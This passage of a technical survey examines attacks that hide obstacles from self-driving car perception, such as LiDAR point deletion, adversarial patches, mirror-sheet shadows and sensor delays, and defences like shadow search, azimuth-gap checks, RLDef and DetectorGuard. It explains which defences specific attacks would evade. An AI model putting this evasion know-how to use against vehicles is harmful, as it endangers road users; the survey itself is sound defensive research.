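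AdROD's response suits an unreliable alarm because a false alarm triggers extra computation rather than an emergency stop. The on-demand mode took about 3% longer than the original detector when idle and about five times as long on average under attack. If the extra detectors find nothing for long enough, AdROD issues a warning and switches them off.

Wu and colleagues do not report how often the alarm goes off without an attack. As a rough estimate, if a detector misses a visible object in 5% of frames, independently each time, three misses in a row begin about once every 8,000 frames, or every four and a half minutes at 30 frames per second. With ten objects in view, that would mean a false alarm about every 27 seconds. The true rate is probably higher, because misses tend to persist under the conditions that cause them (*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*,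 2019).

Data from ordinary driving also suggest that tracks often end without an attack. *Immortal Tracker* (2021) examined 2,891 cases in which an existing tracker gave the same vehicle a new identity on Waymo's validation recordings. In all but one, the tracker had ended the old track too early. The recordings total a little over an hour, so an alarm for each of these endings would have sounded more than 40 times a minute. This count includes vehicles in every direction, many of them presumably behind other traffic. An alarm restricted to unobstructed objects in the ego vehicle's own lane should sound much less often, but none of these studies measures its false alarm rate.

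A trained classifier might separate real misses from harmless track endings better than a count of frames. *Failing to Learn* (2017) combined tracking with a comparison between two cameras to find objects a detector had missed, and reached an average precision of 0.94 out of 1 for one detector on KITTI. It was designed to find errors in large collections of recordings, where a false alarm does far less harm than on the road. *TRIM* (2026) looks for missed objects in the internal activations of a LiDAR detector, and found them more reliably from several successive scans than from one. Both deal with ordinary detector failures, so their results may not carry over to an attacker who tries to make the failure look normal.

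### LiDAR checks that compare successive scans

Two well-known LiDAR defences, 3D-TC2 and ADoPT, compare current scans with recent ones, but their published tests include only fake objects. 3D-TC2 uses earlier scans to predict which cells of an overhead map should contain a vehicle. It then checks the cells under each box that the detector reports. If most of them should be background, 3D-TC2 flags the object because the earlier scans don't account for it.

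*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* predicts that 3D-TC2 would also catch an object that disappears abruptly, but not one hidden throughout the approach. The version in the paper seems unable to catch even an abrupt disappearance. It starts from reported boxes, as PercepGuard does, so when a box is missing, it has no cells to look up. To catch a removal, it would have to start from the cells where a vehicle should be and look for a box there. Its prediction uses 20 earlier scans, about one second of driving, so if an attack deleted the car's points, the car would soon drop out of the history too.

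*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares the points themselves, without using bounding boxes. It estimates how the points in ten earlier scans have moved, shifts them to their expected current positions and merges them with the new scan. It then groups neighbouring points into clusters. A cluster that contains only new points may be a fake object, because it has no match in the earlier scans.

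In the ADoPT paper's tests on fake objects that appeared in a single scan, the method detected 95% to 98% of dense fakes with a false alarm rate of 4.5%, and 85% of sparse ones with a false alarm rate of 9.3%. 3D-TC2 had false alarm rates of 16% to 21% in the same tests. Even 4.5% is high for a check that runs continuously, because at ten scans per second it would mean a false alarm about every two seconds.

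The reverse comparison would look for clusters that contain only old points, where something used to be and no longer is. Cho and colleagues leave removal attacks to future work, and their false alarm rates don't show how well this version would perform. A car that passes behind a van would also leave a cluster of old points, so the check would again have to recognise occlusion. It would also have to be much faster, because ADoPT took 2.1 seconds to process a scan, during which the ego vehicle would drive more than 31 metres. A coarser setting cut this to 0.7 seconds, or about 10 metres, but reduced accuracy.

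## Finding traces of a hidden object in the same sensor's data

When an attack hides the stopped car from the start, earlier scans don't help, and any remaining evidence is in the current scan or image. A check can use this evidence if it reads the data before the detector reduces it to a list of detected objects.

### The shadow behind a car

A LiDAR on a car's roof normally records points on the road all around it. An object blocks the pulses that would have reached the road behind it, which leaves an empty region called a LiDAR shadow. Suppose the LiDAR is $h = 1.8$ metres above the road, and the stopped car is $H = 1.5$ metres tall and $d = 20$ metres away. If we treat the car as a flat screen, the lowest pulse that clears its roof reaches the road at a distance of

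$$x = \frac{d\,h}{h - H} = \frac{20 \times 1.8}{0.3} = 120 \text{ metres}$$

The shadow therefore runs from 20 to 120 metres. It widens with distance, from 1.8 metres wide at the car to 2.7 metres wide at a range of 30 metres. A traffic cone half a metre tall in the same place would leave a shadow less than 8 metres long, and an object taller than the LiDAR would leave one with no far end.

A car's shadow can remain after an attack moves the car's points. A pulse that hits the rear of the car 75 centimetres above the road is descending by about 5 centimetres per metre. If the attack moves the resulting point two metres back, the point is about 65 centimetres above the road, and the road surface beneath it still has no points.

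*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* turns this into a search for obstacles that are missing from the object list:

1. Take a thin layer of the point cloud at ground level, in a region 30 metres long and 10 metres wide ahead of the ego vehicle.
2. Divide the layer into cubes 0.3 metres across and group neighbouring empty cubes into shadows.
3. Trace a narrow cone from each empty cube back to the LiDAR and collect the points inside it.
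4. Discard the points that lie inside a box on the object list.
5. Group the remaining points. Each group is an obstacle that casts a shadow but has no box.

In 7,480 KITTI scenes, the search linked 98.4% of the 10,426 labelled objects in the region to a shadow. Those it missed were near the edge of the region, so their shadows fell outside it. The false positive rate was 11.9%, but many of these detections were road dividers and traffic lights, solid objects that KITTI does not label. The search's boxes were much too small, with an average IoU of 33%, but their near edge was within 1.8 metres of the true one on average, which is probably accurate enough for braking.

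The experiment simulated an attack by deleting an object's label and leaving its points unchanged, so the 98.4% measures how well the search finds objects whose points are intact. This reasonably represents an attack that only lowers the detector's score, but not one that changes the points.

The search also took 36.5 seconds per scene on an ordinary desktop processor. In that time, an ego vehicle at 15 metres per second would drive almost 550 metres. The paper suggests using the search offline to analyse recordings. A faster version would still cover only the first 30 metres, so the ego vehicle would have to brake hard for the stopped car.

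An adaptive attacker could also inject false points into the shadow so that the road behind the car no longer looks empty. The paper leaves this attack to future work.

### Free-space tests and fake cars

Researchers first used shadows to expose fake objects. Shadow-Catcher, an earlier defence from the same group, takes a box reported by the detector and calculates where the object's shadow should fall. If that region contains points, the laser has apparently passed through the object, so the object is probably fake. According to the paper on the shadow search, Shadow-Catcher is "blind to an object hiding adversary" because a hidden object has no box from which to calculate a shadow.

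CARLO, another defence against fake objects, tests for free space by tracing the laser pulses through each reported box. A real car stops most of the pulses, whereas a fake one made of a few injected points lets most of them through. Of 200 pulses aimed at the box, for example, a real car might stop 180 and a fake one only 20. If too much of the box is free space, CARLO removes the object from the list.

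Cao and colleagues tested CARLO against their deletion attack. When the attack removed all of an object's points, it succeeded every time, with or without CARLO. When it removed only some of them, CARLO made the attack slightly easier. The table shows the average width of the sector the attack had to delete to hide an object from the PointPillars detector.

| Object | PointPillars alone | PointPillars with CARLO |
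|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 3.34° | 2.70° |
| Vehicle | 8.77° | 7.98° |

(These sectors are wider than the ones reported earlier for PointPillars, apparently because any overlap between the box and the object counted as a detection in this test.)

PointPillars can sometimes still detect a car from the few points an attack leaves. But a real car with few points looks much like a fake one, so CARLO deletes the detection. A defence that can only delete detections can't restore a missing object, and it may delete one that the attack only partly hid.

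### When the attack deletes the points

Cao and colleagues also rebuilt the shadow search and ran it on 80 scenes, after deleting the points of a pedestrian or vehicle from each. The search fails without points near the shadow, and it detected none of these attacks. On normal scenes, their version linked 92.9% of objects to a shadow.

They propose two replacements. The first, Fake Shadow Detection, looks for shadows that no known object explains. It projects the objects found by Autoware's clustering step onto the ground to work out their expected shadows, then subtracts these from the empty regions in the scan. If more than about 15 cubic metres of shadow remains, it raises an alarm. It detected 91.2% of the same 80 attacks and raised false alarms in 17.5% of 80 normal scenes. Like the shadow search, it requires heavy computation.

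Cao and colleagues' other proposal is much simpler. A LiDAR almost always gets a return in every horizontal direction, if only from the road close to the car, but the deletion attack empties a whole sector, road included. The defense sorts all the points by horizontal angle, or azimuth, and raises an alarm if there is a gap of more than one degree. This takes about 8 milliseconds per scan.

The azimuth check detected all 3,000 simulated attacks, which isn't surprising, since deleting a sector creates the gap that the check detects. It also detected all 611 attacked scans recorded with a real LiDAR and raised no alarm on 75 normal ones. On the 7,480 KITTI scenes, the false alarm rate was 0.02%, or one or two scenes. At ten scans per second, the same rate would mean about seven false alarms an hour, far fewer than for most checks covered so far.

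An alarm gives the direction and width of the gap but not what is in it. That might be enough in the case of the stopped car, because the planner could treat the sector as unknown and slow down. Cao and colleagues did not test any such response.

The azimuth check works only if the sector is completely empty. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect attacks that move an object's points behind it, because the moved points keep their direction and leave no gap. The HFR attack, which scatters points at random along their rays, would probably escape it for the same reason. The Velodyne VLP-16 records about 80 points per degree, so if HFR removed 90% of them, about eight per degree would remain and the sector would not be empty.

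The stronger attack by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues could also be a problem, even though it can remove every point in its target area, because that area is 16 degrees high and many LiDARs scan a taller band. The road just in front of the ego vehicle and buildings above the target area could still return points at the same horizontal angles. A designer could check each row of laser pulses separately for gaps, but rows that point at the sky are normally empty, so the check would need a model of which pulses should return.

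### A second LiDAR

Many self-driving cars carry several LiDARs with overlapping fields of view, so one may still record an object that an attack has hidden from another. In *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues tested this in a simulator with Autoware's CenterPoint detector. They attacked a LiDAR in the middle of the roof and added either a second LiDAR directly above it or one on each side.

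Moving up to 400 of each vehicle's points cut the share of vehicles detected to about 30% with a single LiDAR, but the share stayed above 99% with two or three. Against a deletion attack 40 degrees wide, one extra LiDAR reduced the attack's success rate on vehicles by about 65%, and two reduced it by about 83%. The pedestrian results are not very informative, because the single-LiDAR system detected fewer than 5% of pedestrians even without an attack.

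These numbers assume that the attack affects only one LiDAR. The two stacked LiDARs were 7 centimetres apart, and the three side by side were 55 centimetres apart, so a laser aimed at one might well reach its neighbour. The deletion attack would have to match the pulse timing of both LiDARs at once, which would be hard. HFR needs less control, so it could be a greater threat to closely spaced sensors.

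Extra LiDARs help the detector find the car, but they don't reveal the attack and can even hide it. Autoware merges the point clouds before it runs the detector, so points from the second LiDAR would fill the gap that the azimuth check is meant to detect. The check would therefore have to run on each LiDAR's data before the merge. Lee and colleagues point out that software could also compare the separate point clouds, since two LiDARs covering the same area should record the same surfaces.

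### Points without a box

If an attacker hides the car by adding objects, nearly all of the car's points remain, so a check doesn't need to start from the car's shadow. It can look for a group of points on the road where the detector has reported nothing. Autoware's clustering step already supplies such groups, as the paper on the shadow search acknowledges.

Unlabelled LiDAR points can reveal a hidden object, but billboards, snow and fog also produce groups of points that the detector rightly leaves unlabelled. A car that braked for all of them would often brake needlessly. *An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses unlabelled points only as a trigger. Its defence, which a later paper calls RLDef, removes the road surface from the scan and groups the remaining points in the lane ahead. If it finds a group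 without a detection box, it slows the vehicle and searches for the points that are misleading the detector.

Suppose the attacker has put a ball on the roof of the stopped car. RLDef places three search boxes somewhere in the suspicious group, deletes the points inside them and runs the detector again. If the deleted points belonged to the ball, the detector should now find the car. A neural network chooses the boxes and improves its choices by trial and error, using the reward

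$$R = C + \alpha I - \beta V$$

$C$ is the detector's new confidence that there is a car. $I$ measures how much the boxes overlap with places where earlier deletions raised that confidence. $V$ is the volume of the boxes, included to make the network less likely to delete the car itself. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. If the search succeeds, RLDef applies the same boxes to the next three scans and confirms the attack if the car appears in at least two of them.

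In tests on KITTI scans, RLDef found between 81% and 97% of hidden cars, depending on the attack and the distance. A search that chose boxes at random found about a third. RLDef took between 2.6 and 5.1 seconds per scan, and an average of 3.6 seconds for cars 60 to 65 metres away. An ego vehicle travelling at a steady 15 metres per second would cover 54 metres in those 3.6 seconds, so the defence depends on the vehicle slowing down before RLDef has confirmed a hidden object.

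Zhang and colleagues also ran RLDef in a driving simulator, with the ego vehicle travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h) towards a hidden car 60 metres ahead. With the defence, the vehicle confirmed the attack about 25 metres from the hidden car and changed lanes. Without it, the detector did not find the car until it was 11 metres away, and the vehicle hit it. By the braking formula from the first section, a deceleration of about 3.6 m/s² would have stopped the vehicle in 11 metres, so the collision may be partly due to the simulator's planner.

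A year later, the same group replaced the slow search. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, make use of the fact that attackers can choose almost any object to hide a car, whereas cars all have roughly similar shapes. A neural network takes the suspicious group of points and estimates the surface of the car inside it, as a set of points $P_v$. For each point $p_i$ in the group, the defence then calculates the squared distance to the nearest point on that surface:

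$$d_i = \min_{p \in P_v} \|p_i - p\|^2$$

It deletes every point for which $d_i$ exceeds a threshold and gives the cleaned scan to the detector. In the example, it deletes the points on the ball because they are too far from the estimated roof, and keeps the points on the car.

The 2025 paper compares several defences against two attacks. In one, the attacker hung billboards from drones around the car. In the other, the attacker tampered with the detector's training data so that the detector would miss the car when there was a ball on its roof. The smoothing defence in the table tries to even out the irregular surfaces of specially made objects. The last column shows how far an ego vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels while the defence and the detector process one scan.

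| Defence | Cars found, billboards | Cars found, ball on roof | Time per scan | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 11.7% | 4.0% | 0.3 s | 4 m |
| Shadow search | 83.3% | 83.3% | 17–18 s | 257–273 m |
| RLDef | 80–87% | 75–82% | 2.1–3.2 s | 32–48 m |
| Surface estimation | 93.3% | 91.7% | 0.06 s | 0.8 m |

Each result comes from about 60 scans, so a difference of two percentage points amounts to a single scan. The difference in speed is much more certain. The new defence and the detector together took about 0.1 seconds on a small computer of the kind that fits in a car.

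The shadow search did fairly well on detection, though not as well as its original 98.4%. Both papers by Zhang and colleagues criticise it for the computation it needs and because it can't tell what type of object it has found. The missing type is a problem because planners such as Autoware's select obstacles partly by type, and a planner also needs the type to predict whether an obstacle is about to move. This seems less serious for an obstacle straight ahead, since a car should stop for anything large and solid. RLDef and surface estimation do provide a type, because the ordinary detector makes the final decision and reports a labelled car.

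In simulated drives past billboards, bus shelters, traffic drums and barricades, the new defence reported a car that wasn't there in at most 2.1% of scans. Most trackers would ignore an isolated false detection.

The surface network learned from examples of the same attacks used to test it, an advantage it might not have on the road. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on two attacks and tested it on two others, it still found 87% to 92% of the cars. When they trained it on random groups of points instead, it found 72% to 90%. In tests with a real LiDAR and parked vehicles, it found 87% to 93% of sedans but only 80% of vans.

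Both defences cover only vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle, though the surface network could learn other shapes. More importantly, they need the hidden car's points, so a laser attack that deletes those points leaves no suspicious group to trigger either defence. The azimuth check, by contrast, can detect a deleted sector but not a car that is still fully visible in the point cloud. The two kinds of check would therefore complement each other, and the azimuth check needs little enough computation to run on every scan.

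### Fake shadows

A LiDAR shadow doesn't prove that an object is in front of it. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues made shadows by laying a flat mirror sheet on the road, an attack they call Shadow Hack. The mirror reflects the laser pulses away from the sensor, which leaves a patch of road without points.

They aimed to create a phantom car. With the LiDAR 10 metres from the sheet, PointPillars reported a car in every scan, and at 15 metres, in 98% of scans. At 5, 20 and 25 metres it reported none. The detector was trained on KITTI, whose labels include some cars that the LiDAR barely recorded. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 contain no points and about a tenth contain ten or fewer. A detector trained on such examples can learn to infer a car mostly from its shadow. The attack failed against detectors trained on nuScenes and Lyft, which label only objects that contain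 points.

Shadow Hack is relevant to checks that use shadows to find hidden objects, even though it doesn't hide anything itself. The original shadow search should be fairly safe from it, because there are no points between a flat mirror and the LiDAR for the search to group into an obstacle. Fake Shadow Detection looks more vulnerable because it treats unexplained empty road as a sign of an attack, and a large enough mirror produces this effect. Puddles might also produce it, since Kobayashi and colleagues note that mirror sheets look like puddles from a distance. The azimuth check should be unaffected, because pulses that pass above the mirror still return from whatever is behind it.

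An attacker who can trigger false alarms doesn't need to defeat the check directly. If an alarm makes the ego vehicle stop, a sheet on the road is enough to block traffic. If engineers respond to the false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, real removals become harder to detect.

Kobayashi and colleagues defend against the phantom cars with BBValidator, which counts the points in each reported box and rejects boxes with too few. To stop every attack in their test, it had to require at least 19 points per box, or 8 if it ignored the lowest 5 centimetres, which may include points from the road. The check barely changed the detector's accuracy on normal KITTI scans.

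BBValidator could do more harm during a removal attack, for the same reason as CARLO. If a laser attack left only 10 points on the stopped car, PointPillars might still detect the car, but BBValidator with a minimum of 19 points would delete the detection. A test on normal scans wouldn't reveal this, because few cars in those scans have so few points.

### Camera evidence beyond the patch

A patch on the stopped car leaves the rest of the car visible to the camera, but the detector may still miss it. In most detectors, each internal feature depends on a large part of the image, so a small patch can influence features far away from it. DetectorGuard, the defence by Xiang and Mittal, runs a second network in which each feature depends only on a small square of the image. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the square is $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring squares start $s$ pixels apart, the patch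 can affect at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features in each direction. In the KITTI tests, $p = 32$, $r = 33$ and $s = 8$, which gives 8 features in each direction, or 64 in total. The image has 2,136 features, so the patch can't affect about 97% of them.

The second network adds up the evidence for each class of object over a sliding window of 8 by 8 features. It sets negative values, which are evidence against a class, to zero, so an attacker trying to hide an object cannot reduce any feature's contribution below zero. Suppose the features in a window contribute 60 units of evidence for a car, the threshold is 20, and the patch can reach features worth 35 units. Whatever the attacker prints on the patch, at least 25 units will remain, which is still above the threshold.

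DetectorGuard marks the places where the evidence exceeds the threshold and compares them with the ordinary detector's boxes. If a large enough group of marks lies outside all the boxes, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. When the detector reports an object that the second network missed, DetectorGuard accepts the detector's result, so a weak second network doesn't remove objects from the list. In this respect, DetectorGuard is safer than CARLO or BBValidator.

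This design allows a mathematical guarantee. For an object in an image, Xiang and Mittal calculate the least evidence that could remain for each allowed position of the patch. If a large enough group of marks always remains, they certify the object. They prove that DetectorGuard will either detect at least part of a certified object or raise an alarm, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

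The guarantee covers few objects, however. On KITTI, with YOLOv4 as the detector, it held for 30.6% of objects when the patch was far from the object, 10.9% when it was close and only 2.1% when it was on the object, as with a patch on the stopped car. A patch that can affect 8 by 8 features can wipe out an entire window, so enough evidence survives only if the object is large in the image.

An uncertified object may still be detected. The guarantee requires that no pattern in any allowed position could succeed, but a real attacker may not find the best one. In the SLAP test described earlier, DetectorGuard caught most of the runs, even though its guarantee doesn't cover SLAP.

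Several other limits matter on the road:

- The proof allows only one patch. Xiang and Mittal describe provable protection against several patches as an open problem.
- The false alarm rate on KITTI was 1.7% of images. At 30 frames per second, that would be about one false alarm every two seconds, unless the system combined the results from several frames.
- An alarm doesn't tell the planner what to do. Xiang and Mittal suggest returning control to the driver, which isn't possible in a robotaxi with no one at the wheel.
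- The comparison ignores class labels, so one object's box can explain the evidence for another. If the detector finds a lorry but misses a pedestrian standing in front of it, the lorry's box also covers the marks for the pedestrian, and there is no alarm.

The guarantee seems to permit this last failure, because it requires only that a box cover part of the object.

SCEME, Li and colleagues' defence based on region proposals, by contrast tests each proposal separately, so a proposal around the pedestrian remains suspicious even if it lies inside the lorry's box. SCEME compares the region's features with those of other proposals for the same object, other objects, the background and the whole scene. It detected hiding attacks well in the tests described earlier.

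However, SCEME can raise many false alarms because it tests every proposal. If a detector makes 100 proposals per image and SCEME wrongly flags 1% of them, it will raise about one false alarm per image. DetectorGuard's second network also has the advantage of not depending on the detector's own proposals.

VOGUES, another camera defence, looks for the parts of a person or vehicle and matches them with the detector's boxes. This could expose a hidden pedestrian if it starts from the parts, because a head, arms and legs without a box would be as suspicious as the unexplained marks in DetectorGuard. If it only checks whether each box contains the right parts, it would miss the pedestrian for the same reason PercepGuard does, which is that a hidden pedestrian has no box to check.

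All three camera defences need some of the object to remain in the image. If strong light has washed out the stopped car, or an attacker inside the system has pasted an empty road over it, there are no features, proposals or parts left to find.

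## Checking one sensor against another, or one car against another

If strong light has washed out the camera's view of the stopped car, the LiDAR still records the car normally. Man and colleagues suggest countering removal attacks by using LiDAR to check what the camera perceives, assuming that an attacker has not compromised both sensors at once. If the two disagree, for example because the LiDAR records a car-sized cluster of points 60 metres ahead and the camera detector lists nothing there, one of the results is wrong, and the check can raise an alarm before anyone knows which.

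### From two sets of measurements to an alarm

A check that compares LiDAR clusters with camera boxes goes through five steps:

1. Align the data in time. If the image is 0.05 seconds older than the scan, an ego vehicle at 15 metres per second has moved 0.75 metres in between, and the check has to correct for that.
2. Align the data in space. The check projects each cluster onto the image, using the known positions and angles of the two sensors.
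3. Match the objects. A cluster and a box belong together if they overlap enough.
4. Set aside objects that only one of the sensors could have seen.
5. Raise an alarm for any remaining object without a match, and decide how the car should respond.

Small errors in the second step can cause false alarms in the fifth. If the assumed angle between the sensors is wrong by half a degree, objects 60 metres away appear shifted sideways by about half a metre. The two outlines of a car 1.8 metres wide would still have an IoU of about 0.55, but those of a pedestrian half a metre wide would no longer overlap.

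The matching has to start from each sensor's objects in turn, so that it doesn't skip a car that the camera detector missed. For an object $o$ in the LiDAR data, the rule is

$$\text{alarm}(o) = \text{found}_L(o) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{found}_C(o) \;\wedge\; \text{visible}_C(o)$$

where $L$ is the LiDAR, $C$ is the camera and $\text{visible}_C(o)$ means that the camera should have been able to see the object. A second rule swaps the sensors.

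The visibility condition prevents many false alarms, because a LiDAR on the roof works in the dark and can detect objects beyond a car that blocks the view of a camera behind the windscreen. But the condition can also let an attacker bypass the check. If the software treats a washed-out part of the image as "not visible", a bright light that hides a car also switches off the check there. The software therefore needs to raise a separate alarm when visibility drops suddenly.

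The last step is the hardest, because an object that only the LiDAR finds could be a real car hidden from the camera or a phantom injected into the LiDAR data. A third sensor could settle the question, though radar is little help with a stopped car, because its echo resembles that of a road sign. Without a third sensor, slowing down seems the safest response, but it lets an attacker who can create a phantom in either sensor's data make the car brake.

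### Why sensor fusion is not a check

Engineers design fusion to produce the most accurate single list of objects, so a fusion system has to resolve every disagreement between sensors, and its output usually doesn't show that they disagreed. The camera images were intact in the deletion attack, but the three fusion systems that lost nearly every object resolved the disagreement in favour of the LiDAR.

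In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues tested a fusion model called MVXNet on mismatched sensor data. When they combined a current camera image with an old LiDAR scan, the model reported a pedestrian who appeared only in the scan. When they combined a current scan with an old image, it left out a pedestrian who appeared only in the image. The model followed the LiDAR both times, which was wrong in the first case and correct in the second, and nothing in its output showed when it was wrong.

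A falsified measurement can also affect a fused result without fully determining it. *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) describes an attack that uses lenses to distort a camera's distance estimates. It recommends fusion with LiDAR or radar as one of the best defences, but adds that the attack could still reduce accuracy if the fusion method still uses the camera's estimates.

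A cross-sensor check therefore has to receive each sensor's results before fusion merges them. The car can still use the fused list for driving while the check runs in parallel.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose that in normal driving the camera detector misses a visible car in 10% of frames and the LiDAR detector misses it in 5%. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the car in $0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.5\%$ of frames, and exactly one misses it in 14%.

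In general, the chance that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{LiDAR misses}) \times P(\text{camera misses} \mid \text{LiDAR misses})$$

and the second factor may be much higher than 10%. A car that is far away or half hidden is hard for both detectors, and heavy rain affects both sensors. The second row of the table assumes that the camera misses the car in half of the frames in which the LiDAR does. In the third row, an attack raises the LiDAR's miss rate to 95% and leaves the camera alone. In the fourth, it also raises the camera's miss rate to 90%. Each row covers 1,000 frames with the car in view.

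| Situation | Both find the car | Only one finds it (alarm) | Neither finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving, independent misses | 855 | 140 | 5 |
| Normal driving, misses that coincide | 875 | 100 | 25 |
| Attack on the LiDAR only | 45 | 860 | 95 |
| Attack on both sensors | 5 | 140 | 855 |

When the misses coincide, the car disappears from both lists five times as often, yet the check raises fewer alarms. An engineer who counted alarms on ordinary recordings might think the check had improved.

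In normal driving, the alarm rate is 14% if the sensors miss objects independently. An attack on the LiDAR alone raises it to 86%, so an alarm is a strong signal of that attack. An attack on both sensors leaves the rate at 14%, so an alarm doesn't help detect it. A cross-sensor check is useful only if the second source doesn't fail together with the first, and the same is true when the second source is another car.

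### Liu and Park's check

*Seeing is Not Always Believing* (Liu and Park, 2021) proposed LIFE, an early check of this kind. According to *A Systematic Survey of Attack Detection and Prevention* (2022), LIFE checks LiDAR data against camera data by matching objects and comparing corresponding points. It covers spoofed LiDAR data, blinded cameras, misaligned sensors, and objects that a detector has missed or invented. The survey describes its performance on KITTI as "average".

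A later retest suggests that false alarms are the main problem. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) reimplemented LIFE's object matching and measured a detection rate of about 80% and a false alarm rate of 26%. At ten scans per second, that would mean more than two false alarms a second if every scan could trigger one. The test compared the ego vehicle's camera with falsified LiDAR data sent by another car, so the rates may differ for two sensors on the same car. The cause of the false alarms should be the same, though, because the comparison inherits the errors of both detectors, and each often gets distant objects wrong.

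Ignoring distant objects and brief disagreements should reduce false alarms. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that most of a detector's ordinary errors on simulated driving data were short-lived, and most wrong boxes were more than 50 metres away. If a check ignored everything beyond 50 metres and raised an alarm only after a disagreement had lasted half a second, the ego vehicle would be 42.5 metres from the stopped car when the alarm sounded. It would have to brake at about 2.6 m/s², which is still moderate.

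### Objects that both sensors miss

An attacker can use the shape of a single object to fool both the camera and LiDAR detectors, without synchronising two separate attacks. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed such an object in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. Changing an object's shape alters both the image and the point cloud, so an attacker can search for one shape that lowers both detectors' scores.

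The search is difficult because parts of the sensing process and the LiDAR detector prevent an attacker from directly calculating how each small change affects the output. Cao, Wang and colleagues built a method that avoids this problem. They report that the attack worked with the approaching car in different positions and was also effective against other fusion algorithms. They also 3D-printed the object and recorded it with a real camera and LiDAR.

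This attack corresponds to the fourth row of the worked example, where both lists lack the object and therefore agree. It is less flexible than a laser attack because it hides only the specially shaped obstacle itself, not an ordinary car that has broken down. The object's points also remain in the scan, so a check that compares camera boxes with unlabelled LiDAR clusters, rather than with the LiDAR detector's boxes, might still detect it.

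### False distances that fit the image

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found another way to defeat the comparison, one that doesn't require attacking the camera. Their frustum attack places false LiDAR points inside the cone of space that an object in the image could occupy. The two sensors then agree on the object's direction, and only the distance is wrong. The project's web page, Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that the attack worked on six perception designs, some using LiDAR alone and others using LiDAR and a camera. The page adds that LIFE would probably miss the attack too.

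The frustum attack makes an object seem closer or farther away, but the same geometry applies to removal. A false return always lies on the same ray as the real one, so if the camera sits close to the LiDAR, a point that an attack moves from the stopped car's bumper to 20 metres behind it still lands on almost the same pixel. A check that only compares positions in the image would match those scattered points with the camera's box and raise no alarm. To catch the attack, the check must also compare distances, which a single camera estimates poorly.

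Two cameras do better. Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022), an article about the frustum attack, suggests that cars may need either this kind of three-dimensional vision or data from nearby cars for full protection. A stereo camera finds the same detail in two images and measures its disparity $\delta$, the number of pixels by which its position differs. The distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{\delta}$$

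where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the lenses. With $f = 1{,}000$ and $B = 0.12$ metres, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels.

Stereo cameras measure depth by matching details between two images, and an attacker can cause false matches. If a pattern repeats every 8 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a disparity of 4 pixels instead of 12, which makes an object 10 metres away seem to be 30 metres away. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) showed that simple repeating patterns give an attacker fine control over the measured distance, because of the way stereo cameras sample pixels and correct for lens alignment. With one commercial camera, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

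For the stopped car, a shift of 20 metres could be serious. If the car is actually 15 metres away, the ego vehicle needs to brake at 7.5 m/s². If it measures the distance as 35 metres, it will calculate that 3.2 m/s² is enough.

The attack also affected a model that fuses stereo images with LiDAR. In a real driving test, half a second of interference was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving system. Existing defences didn't work, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose one that uses the similarity scores from the matching process to detect and suppress false depths.

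Camouflage can have a similar effect. In *Cheating Stereo Matching*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) covered a whole vehicle with a texture that makes it merge into the background in the depth map. They optimised the texture for both cameras at once. The second camera adds a measurement, but it records the same surface from almost the same place, so a single pattern can be made to mislead both.

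### A LiDAR scan that arrives late

Shahriar and colleagues' attack, DejaVu, delays one sensor's data without changing its content. Unlike most attacks in earlier sections, it requires access to the car's internal network. The attacker can disrupt the clocks that synchronize the sensors, forge a message's timestamp, or replay an old message with a new timestamp. The fusion software then combines a current image with an outdated scan.

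Delaying the LiDAR by a single frame cut average precision for cars by up to 88.5%. Tracking depended more on the camera, and a three-frame camera delay cut a standard measure of tracking accuracy by 73%. In simulations with Autoware, the attack caused both collisions and braking for objects that weren't there.

The 88.5% doesn't mean that nearly nine in ten cars vanished, because a car detected in slightly the wrong place can also count as a miss. At ten scans per second, an ego vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres between scans, so the old scan puts a stopped car ahead 1.5 metres too far away. If that car is 4.5 metres long, its true box and the shifted one have an IoU of $3/6 = 0.5$, which is a miss under KITTI's threshold of 0.7. A longer delay is more dangerous, because a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road may be missing from the old scan.

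Shahriar and colleagues argue that checks for conflicts between sensors catch crude spoofing but miss small delays. The geometry supports this. A stopped car at 61.5 metres looks only 2.5% smaller than one at 60 metres, so the two outlines in the image have an IoU of about 0.95. But delays small enough to escape such a check also displace objects very little. If the scan is old enough for a pedestrian to be missing from it, the camera detector should still find the pedestrian, and a check that kept both lists of detections would find the mismatch. Much of the harm seems to come from fusion models that perform badly when their inputs are slightly misaligned, which adding a check wouldn't fix.

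### Asking another car

A car coming the other way has separate sensors and sees the stopped car from the front. If it sends its object list, the ego vehicle can convert the positions to its own coordinates and check for objects missing from its own list. Message standards for this exist in Europe and the United States.

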